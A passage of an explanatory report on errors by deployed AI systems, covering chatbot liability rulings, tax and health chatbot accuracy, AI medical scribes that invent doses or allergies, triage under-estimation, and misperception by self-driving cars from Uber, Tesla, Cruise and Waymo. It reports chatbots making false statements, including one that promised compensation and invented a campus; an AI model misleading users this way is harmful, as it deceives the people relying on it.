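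The company also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and check what they read. Sookman had raised a similar doubt about *Moffatt* in National Magazine, asking whether it is reasonable to rely on a system known to be unreliable. The Hamm judges found that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They reasoned that the company would hardly have installed the chatbot if customers generally distrusted such answers. They did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question. The judgment is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

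A Munich court also ruled against Google over AI-written search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in January 2026. A user had asked a general AI app about a university, and it invented a campus. When the user objected, the app promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in that court. The user sued for nearly 10,000 yuan (about US$1,400), according to Sixth Tone. The judges dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. They held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, and that the developer had not authorized it to make one on the company's behalf. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts require fault by the provider, so an error alone does not create liability.

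Rivers and the Hangzhou judges both rejected the idea that a chatbot can be legally responsible for its own statements. Rivers therefore held the airline responsible, while the Hangzhou judges concluded that nobody had made the promise. Much of the difference comes from the facts. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares on the airline's own website, whereas the Chinese developer ran a general assistant that made a mistake about somebody else's campus. Rivers also awarded damages for a false statement rather than enforcing a promise, although the award roughly equaled the discount Moffatt had expected. A Chinese court might well treat an airline's support chatbot differently.

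No American court appeared to have decided a similar case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving toward strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for chatbots on companies' own websites. *Moffatt* came close to this in practice, because Rivers found negligence with almost no evidence about the airline's precautions.

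It is also unclear whether the company that built an AI system owes anything to its client's customers. National Magazine describes how a business like Air Canada could bring the developer into a customer's lawsuit and argue that the chatbot was defective. The developer would probably reply that the business had trained the chatbot badly.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Moffatt's loss was small, but nobody has established how many other customers received the same advice. If a chatbot's error costs 1,000 customers $650 each, and ten of them sue and win, the company pays $6,500 in damages and keeps $643,500 in fares that its chatbot had told people they could reclaim. Even with a screenshot, Moffatt spent 15 months getting $812.02. Many people would give up sooner or have no record of the chat.

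A company that automates support saves on wages but leaves customers to do most of the checking. A warning that answers may be wrong would shift even more of that work to them. Sookman notes that companies commonly disclaim liability for hallucinations in their terms of service, though Air Canada does not seem to have relied on such a term. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, but they will have to if courts accept broad disclaimers.

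Bad publicity can change these incentives. Cursor's customers were software developers who compared their experiences online within days and could easily cancel. An airline passenger with an urgent flight has much less power. Lawsuits by consumer associations suit small, widespread losses better than individual claims do, since one order can stop an error for everyone. The Hamm court awarded the association only €260 in costs but threatened the company with a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation.

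A company has more reason to check an AI system's answers when its own staff rely on them, because an invented policy would waste the company's working time. *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reports that by December 2025, the system handled 80 percent of support tickets from employees of Cursor's maker.

### How often support systems are wrong

In one of the few public tests of a customer-service chatbot, Canada's Auditor General asked the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions and got two accurate answers. Other publicly available AI chatbots answered five of six correctly, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). Charlie chose from prepared scripts, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so it could be wrong without hallucinating.

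Six questions are too few to establish an error rate. Two correct answers out of six are consistent with a true accuracy from about 4 to 78 percent. That range includes the 70 percent that Charlie had reached in the agency's own tests, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025). Charlie had received more than 18 million questions since its launch in 2020, so even 70 percent accuracy throughout would have produced about 5.4 million wrong answers.

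The agency's human staff did no better on general questions. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres* reports that they accurately answered 17 percent of questions about individual taxes and just over 54 percent of those about business taxes or benefits. The agency objects that the 17 percent figure comes from only 167 calls, but that is enough to show that most answers were wrong. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) reports that staff did much better on questions about a caller's own account, with 94 percent accuracy in the agency's reviews. An accuracy figure for a support service, human or automated, therefore means little unless we know what people asked.

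In November 2025 the agency replaced Charlie's scripts with generative AI, which had been about 90 percent accurate in tests before release. The agency said it could not confirm the accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction, but a random sample of 1,000 answers would be enough to estimate an accuracy near 90 percent to within about two percentage points. The agency already checks its human staff by sampling, and completed more than 130,000 such reviews in the 2024–25 fiscal year.

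## Errors in medical transcription, advice and devices

Researchers have measured AI errors more closely in medicine than in customer service, but there are few confirmed injuries. An error can reach a patient through the medical record, a chatbot's advice or a device in the operating room.

### Invented speech

OpenAI's Whisper, first released in 2022, turns speech into text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it in spring 2023 on 13,140 short recordings of people answering interview questions and retelling stories such as Cinderella. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran each recording through Whisper twice, then manually checked cases where the two transcripts differed and were longer than a human transcript.

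Whisper invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent. In one, the speaker broke off after saying that Cinderella danced with the prince, and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!", a phrase common in online videos. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38 percent contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a link to a website. The true error rate was probably higher, because the method missed anything that Whisper invented in the same words both times it transcribed a recording.

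Pauses seem to be part of the cause of Whisper's invented text. On average, recordings of people with aphasia contained little or no speech for 41 percent of their length, compared with 15 percent for other speakers. Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2 percent of the others. Longer pauses still predicted invented text after the researchers controlled for aphasia, age, sex and education. Medical consultations also have pauses, such as when a doctor examines the patient or types.

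These rates are out of date. When the researchers reran the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Chance can't explain much of that improvement, because the totals imply that 125 of the recordings had failed in both spring runs. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no invented text on the same recordings, but the comparison favored them because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed.

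Later versions of Whisper still have trouble with silence. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3 percent of recordings that contained no speech. The figure isn't comparable with the 1.4 percent, because most ordinary recordings are mainly speech.

### From a consultation to a clinical note

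An AI scribe transcribes a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. It can make errors both in transcribing the words and in summarizing them.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. No real patients took part, and many of the recordings used actors. An AI model searched every note 12 times, looking for one particular kind of problem in each of 11 searches and for anything else in the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived, which the researchers estimate represent about 265 distinct errors, came from 177 notes, or 31.3 percent. They included these:

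- A doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose.
- A patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.
- A doctor decided against a thumb splint and chose a wrist brace, and the note said that the patient had received the splint.
- A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy.

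The last error could do the most harm. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who trusted the note might withhold it. The scribe had filled a gap in the recording with a definite medical claim, and a later reader could not tell from the wording that it was a guess.

Two of the scribes also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the doctor said an examination was impossible, but the note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash.

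Mishearing cannot explain all the errors. One scribe received written transcripts instead of audio, and 21 percent of its notes still contained at least one error. It was also the only one of the three that repeatedly left out diagnoses the doctor had stated, such as gastroenteritis. The two that received audio had errors in 40 and 42 percent of their notes, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products because the scribes received the consultations in different ways.

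In a real clinic, the software might take the patient's name, sex and visit date from existing records, which would prevent some of these mistakes. Excluding invented identities and dates, the overall rate falls to 24.8 percent.

### Who counts the errors

Fox and colleagues found that the error rate depended heavily on the reviewers' instructions. For a fifth of the notes, they had the same model review the same possible errors under a strict standard and a lenient one. Under the strict standard, the model confirmed 9.3 percent of the possible errors, and 28 percent of these notes had at least one confirmed error. Under the lenient standard, it confirmed 79 percent, and 97 percent of the notes had at least one.

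Human checks did not settle which standard was right. A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected findings mixed into their samples to be real errors. Either the strict count misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when asked to confirm a mistake.

Doctors who rated notes from their own visits reported fewer problems. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describes a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors assessed 356 drafts. They found hallucinations in 11.5 percent of the drafts and omissions in 18 percent. In 5.3 percent they found an error that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. The doctors knew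 what had happened at each visit, but they could report only the errors they noticed. They had volunteered, and most rated fewer drafts than the organizers requested, so the sample may not be typical.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 AI scribes for health professionals. Accuracy counted for about 4 percent of the points, and a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval. Each vendor submitted notes on the same two simulated consultations. Twelve of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented information, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

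These percentages are shares of products that failed at least once, so they don't mean that 60 percent of notes name the wrong drug. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, adds that the results apply to tools in use through summer 2025. The vendors could also produce their notes in private, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. If any did, their scribes ordinarily performed worse than the test suggests.

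### Advice about when to seek care

Health advice from a chatbot can reach a patient without any clinician seeing it. A 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026) found that 32 percent of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

The main danger is under-triage, treating a case as less urgent than it is. OpenAI launched a health version of its chatbot, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, and within weeks reported about 40 million daily users. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the tool's first independent safety test. Researchers wrote 60 cases, and three doctors judged how urgent each was. The researchers then gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of every case, changing details such as the patient's race or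 whether someone played down the symptoms.

ChatGPT Health understated the urgency of 51.6 percent of the emergencies. In one asthma case, its explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised waiting. It also overstated the urgency of 64.8 percent of the cases that were suitable for home care, which can send people to crowded emergency departments unnecessarily.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 51.6 percent figure represents 33 of 64 answers, all based on only four cases. Those cases cover two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). ChatGPT Health answered three of the four correctly in their standard versions, so the added details may have caused many of the errors, though four answers are too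 few to be sure.

The test also required an answer from A to D and allowed no follow-up questions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a news site for British doctors, that this did not reflect how people typically use the product. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not access ChatGPT Health in their region, so they gave the four emergencies to six other models in several formats.

| Question and answer format | Emergencies under-triaged |
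|---|---|
| Original question, answered with a letter | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answered with a letter | 21% |
| Patient-style message, answered in the model's own words | 50% |

Free text, the most natural format, produced the worst results, although OpenAI's objection might suggest it would produce the best. However, all the free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, one level below going to the emergency department immediately on the scale. Many free-text answers also told patients to seek faster care if they noticed certain signs. Such advice could be safe if the patient checks for them but dangerous otherwise.

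In another test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used a new asthma case that AI models had drafted under a doctor's direction, and the format had the opposite effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in its own words. Chatbots clearly under-triage some emergencies, but these results don't support a single figure for how often this happens.

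A chatbot's stated confidence is little help in spotting its errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underrated 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They also reported high confidence in 95.6 percent of all their ratings, so the 23 errors do not suggest that their confidence was higher when they were wrong.

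ChatGPT Health's crisis warnings were misleading in a more consistent way. OpenAI designed the product to direct people at high risk of suicide to a US crisis line. According to Mount Sinai, the warning appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm. A family member who had seen the warning appear for mild distress could be wrongly reassured when it didn't appear.

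### The TruDi lawsuits

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These unconfirmed reports describe injuries to at least ten people up to November 2025.

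Two patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a stroke after an operation in June 2022, and Donna Fernihough had one on the day of her operation in May 2023. In both cases the surgeon allegedly damaged a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. Ralph alleges in her suit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it.

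Reuters could not verify these allegations, and both suits were still open when it reported on them. Acclarent denies the claims. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. The same surgeon performed both operations, which makes it harder to separate the device's effect from other causes.

The increase in reports still deserves attention, because they rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. The number of operations would have had to grow roughly ninefold to explain that increase by itself, and Reuters does not give the number of operations. Publicity about the AI features could also have made hospitals more likely to report problems.

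Even if TruDi showed an instrument in the wrong place, its AI was not necessarily at fault. Acclarent has said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses, so tracking an instrument may be a separate function. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records a recall the company began in September 2023 because the displayed position of a curette (a scraping instrument) could differ from its real position. The record points to a software problem but doesn't mention AI, and it doesn't establish what caused either stroke.

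The AI Incident Database lists Fernihough's case as Incident 1528 and Ralph's as Incident 1436. Both entries draw on the Reuters investigation and describe the AI's role as alleged, so neither can be counted as a confirmed AI injury.

### What device reports can show

Reuters counted at least 1,401 FDA reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of 1,357 products that use AI. At least 115 of them, about 8 percent, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The total overstates AI failures, because a monitor that uses AI can also fail from a flat battery or a broken part. But the count of 115 may be too low, since a nurse who sees a wrong reading may not know that software produced it.

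The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The agency warns that such reports often lack detail, sometimes describe the same event more than once and can't establish blame by themselves. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event, and attributed some of the other reports to problems with how the data appeared on screen. The company has an interest in that conclusion and declined to explain each case fully.

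Recalls are firmer evidence, because a company has to identify a problem with its product. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, Reuters reported. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules. Limited testing could be one reason. Most AI devices don't have to be tested on patients, and a manufacturer can get authorization by citing an earlier device that had no AI.

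### Why few injuries are confirmed

Many errors are caught before they can hurt anyone. The doctors in the California pilot changed a median of 9 percent of the words in their drafts. If a doctor deletes a wrong dose before signing, the AI Incident Database would not count it as an incident. But the doctors made no changes to 14.9 percent of the notes that had editing data.

When an error gets through, the patient's illness can hide it. If a patient with chest pain goes without aspirin because an AI scribe noted an allergy the patient didn't have, and then dies, the doctors will probably attribute the death to a heart attack. Somebody could connect the death to the scribe only by comparing the note with a recording of the earlier consultation, if one still existed. A person with asthma who waits a day on a chatbot's advice may also arrive at the hospital much sicker, and the staff have no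 particular reason to ask about the chatbot.

Someone who suspects an AI error also needs a place to report it. Health authorities in England have told hospitals and doctors to use only AI scribes on the medical regulator's device register, which should make errors easier to handle as safety problems. Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note, so investigators might not be able to tell whether anyone had read it.

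A high error rate can lead to few known injuries. Suppose 5.3 percent of drafts contain a potentially serious error, as in the California pilot, and doctors correct 95 percent of these errors. Suppose also that one in 50 of the remaining errors injures a patient, and that people recognize and report one injury in ten. Only the first figure comes from data, and the rest are assumptions. A million drafts would then contain 53,000 potentially serious errors and lead to 53 injuries, of which about five would become known.

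The incident record has the kind of gap this would produce. Atherton listed 11 incidents involving chatbots and personal safety between May and July 2026. At least ten concern violence, stalking, self-harm, delusions or material unsuitable for a child, rather than a missed diagnosis or delayed treatment. His descriptions of the ten themes mention clinical navigation but not clinical notes.

The gap could also mean that doctors catch nearly all the errors and that few patients come to harm. Error rates and incident counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. A health system could find out by introducing scribes at randomly chosen clinics first, then comparing medication errors and emergency admissions there with those at clinics that do not have them yet.

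### Benefits to set against the errors

AI tools can help with the same medical tasks in which they make mistakes. Reuters notes that image-analysis software can find tumors that doctors overlook. Medtronic says its AI greatly reduced false alerts from heart monitors while keeping the true ones, though it also warns in its literature that the software can misclassify real abnormal rhythms. Fewer false alerts save staff time and spare patients worry, but whether this is worthwhile depends on how many real events the monitor misses.

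*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), one of the larger chatbot experiments, compared a simple chatbot with two versions of a more complex AI agent that prepares people for a doctor's visit. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health than the chatbot's, and safety was similarly high for all three. People who used the agents were also more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

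This study is good evidence that careful design improves a health chatbot. But every participant used AI, so it can't show whether using a chatbot is better than using none. Participants also answered the survey immediately after the conversation, before they could know whether it would help at the visit.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a system called AMIE in a primary care clinic, where patients talked to it before urgent appointments. Of 114 patients, 100 completed the conversation, and system failures stopped five of the other 14. A trial of this size can show that the approach is workable, but it cannot rule out rare harmful errors. Even if none of the 100 patients had been harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3 percent.

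Scribes are useful mainly because they save time. Taylor cites earlier research suggesting that they shorten the work on each note and may reduce burnout among doctors. But their notes seem to be worse than those people write. HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) describes a study in which 30 raters compared notes by 11 scribes and 18 people on five standard cases and gave the AI notes lower scores. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

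Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which raters found hallucinations in 31 percent of the AI notes and in 20 percent of the notes doctors had written for the same visits. On that measure, about two-thirds of the apparent error rate would have existed without AI, and the scribe added the other 11 percentage points while saving time.

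## Vehicles that misread the road

An automated car acts on its reading of the road within a fraction of a second, whereas a doctor can correct a draft note before signing it. The car also logs what its sensors detected and what its software calculated, so crash investigators can often find the step that went wrong.

### From sensor to brake

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, took apart the driving system of the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a chain of six steps:

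1. Sensing: a lidar unit on the roof measured distances with laser pulses, out to more than 100 meters. Radars reached up to 180 meters, and cameras covered every direction.
2. Classification: the software labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.
3. Tracking: it linked successive detections of the same object to work out the object's speed and direction.
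4. Prediction: it gave the object a likely goal based on its label, and combined this with the track to estimate where the object would go.
5. Planning: it chose a speed and path that kept clear of the predicted paths.
6. Braking and steering: the car carried out the plan, within limits on how hard it could brake.

Misperception is a failure to correctly detect, classify or predict what is on the road. Even if the later steps work as designed, the car can still crash, because it avoids objects only where its software predicts they will be.

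### Tempe, second by second

On the night of March 18, 2018, the car, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's driving system, was traveling at about 44 mph. A 49-year-old woman was walking across the road from the left, pushing a bicycle, at a place with no crosswalk. The log records how the software labelled her and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
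| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

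Each time her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object that was either standing still or doing what objects with that label usually do. For a vehicle or a bicycle, that meant continuing along its lane. The discarded positions would have shown that she was walking steadily toward the car's path.

The design also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk and assigned them no goal. The system could still have used her speed to predict that she would cross if it had continually labelled her a pedestrian, but it never did so.

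At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and classified the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one that needed harder or more sudden braking than the software's limits allowed. The software then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the human operator to step in. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

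The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Because the car could no longer avoid her within its limits, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

These faults remained even though Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, according to the NTSB's final crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

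### How much difference braking would have made

At 43 mph, or 19.2 meters per second, a car covers about 107 meters in 5.6 seconds. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of

*v*² ÷ 2*a* = 19.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 26 meters

The sensors therefore detected her at about four times the distance the car needed to stop. Even at 1.2 seconds, with 23 meters left, immediate braking would have cut the impact speed to

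√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 23) ≈ 7 meters per second

That is about 15 mph. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, the impact would have had roughly 15 percent of the energy of the real one.

This calculation assumes that the car held a constant speed until it braked, that the woman would have been at the same point whenever it arrived, and that the brakes reached full force instantly. The third assumption makes the most difference. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. The same calculation with other braking limits gives very different results:

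| Braking that starts 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 7 m/s², built up at Uber's limit of 5 m/s³ | 34 mph |
| 7 m/s², built up at 20 m/s³, Uber's limit after the crash | 22 mph |
| 7 m/s², instantly | 15 mph |
| 9 m/s², instantly | None: stops 2.6 meters short |

The 9 m/s² in the last row is the deceleration police calculated the SUV could reach on that road. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so even with full braking, the SUV might still have hit her at low speed.

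Predicting the woman's path correctly would have been better than braking late. If the software had done so when it first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped without exceeding any of Uber's braking limits. With Uber's slow build-up of braking force, the car needed about 39 meters to stop, the distance it covered in two seconds at that speed.

Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing the car helped partly by giving her more time to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the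 result.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's track when the label changed, and removed the one-second delay. When the company replayed the sensor data, the new version classified the woman correctly at 88 meters and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records show she was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

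It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown them looking away. Research on how badly people monitor reliable machines suggests these lapses were foreseeable. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

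The probable cause was the operator's inattention, but Uber had designed the car to rely on her for emergency braking. The crash happened only because her inattention coincided with the errors in classification, prediction and braking, and Uber could have prevented it by fixing any one of them.

### A Tesla and a Cruise robotaxi

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot drove into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The NTSB's 2020 report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation and a Crash Attenuator*, traces the crash to how the car followed lane markings. Autopilot steered out of the lane and into the space between the highway and an exit ramp. With no car ahead, it then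 sped up toward the 75 mph the driver had set, and the car hit the barrier at about 71 mph.

The Tesla's collision warning and automatic braking did not respond, because Tesla had not designed them to detect that kind of barrier. The car detected no hands on the wheel during the last six seconds, and the driver had probably been playing a game on his phone. The NTSB included both Autopilot's steering and the driver's distraction in its probable cause. The driver had told his family that the car steered toward the same barrier, so Autopilot had probably made a similar error before.

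The worst error in the Cruise crash came after the impact. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the suspension order from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

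Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in a recall report that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Moving out of traffic is often sensible after a minor side impact, so the plan suited the crash the software had inferred. A human driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would be very unlikely to drive on.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated that, without new software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a million miles of testing would have had at least a 90 percent chance of missing the fault.

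### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. In September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation that October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

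The cause was an unexpected interaction between two parts of the software. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

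Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault but no collisions. Before deciding on a recall, its safety board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

The violations continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This failure differed from the one Waymo had fixed because a person had supplied the wrong classification.

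By then the Austin school district had counted 24 violations, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta. The 19 is probably an earlier count, although the article appeared ten months later.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, called a recall query, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. The problem had continued, but the fix may still have helped, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the fix was much longer. If, for example, there were 12 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the ten months after it, most would have happened after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by three-quarters.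 *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, though violations can go uncited.

Some collisions near schools may involve no misreading. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA. The child had minor injuries. Investigators will have to work out whether the software should have slowed sooner, given the children and the crossing guard nearby.

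### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered a construction zone. Five of them happened on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

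Waymo said that in the Bay Area cases, the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first would be a perception error and the second a planning error, which better sensors would not fix. Waymo decided on a recall in June. Its update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25.

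The incidents started again in the fall. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the last three came just after a November 6 software update that Waymo intended to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes.

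California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) attributes the decision to two incidents. Three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates the Highway 101 incident to November 5, so it may be separate from the three entries on November 9, or one of the dates may be wrong.

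Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets. It was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On November 19, the company filed two more recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the first, over closed freeway lanes, involved a problem that had caused no collisions or injuries and that Waymo was still working to fix. The second recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer until something briefly blocked the officer from view. This suggests that the software stopped acting on an instruction once the person giving it was out of sight, a weakness that would resemble the lost tracks in Tempe.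 Waymo had finished updating its cars for this problem on November 6.

### Reconciling the vehicle counts

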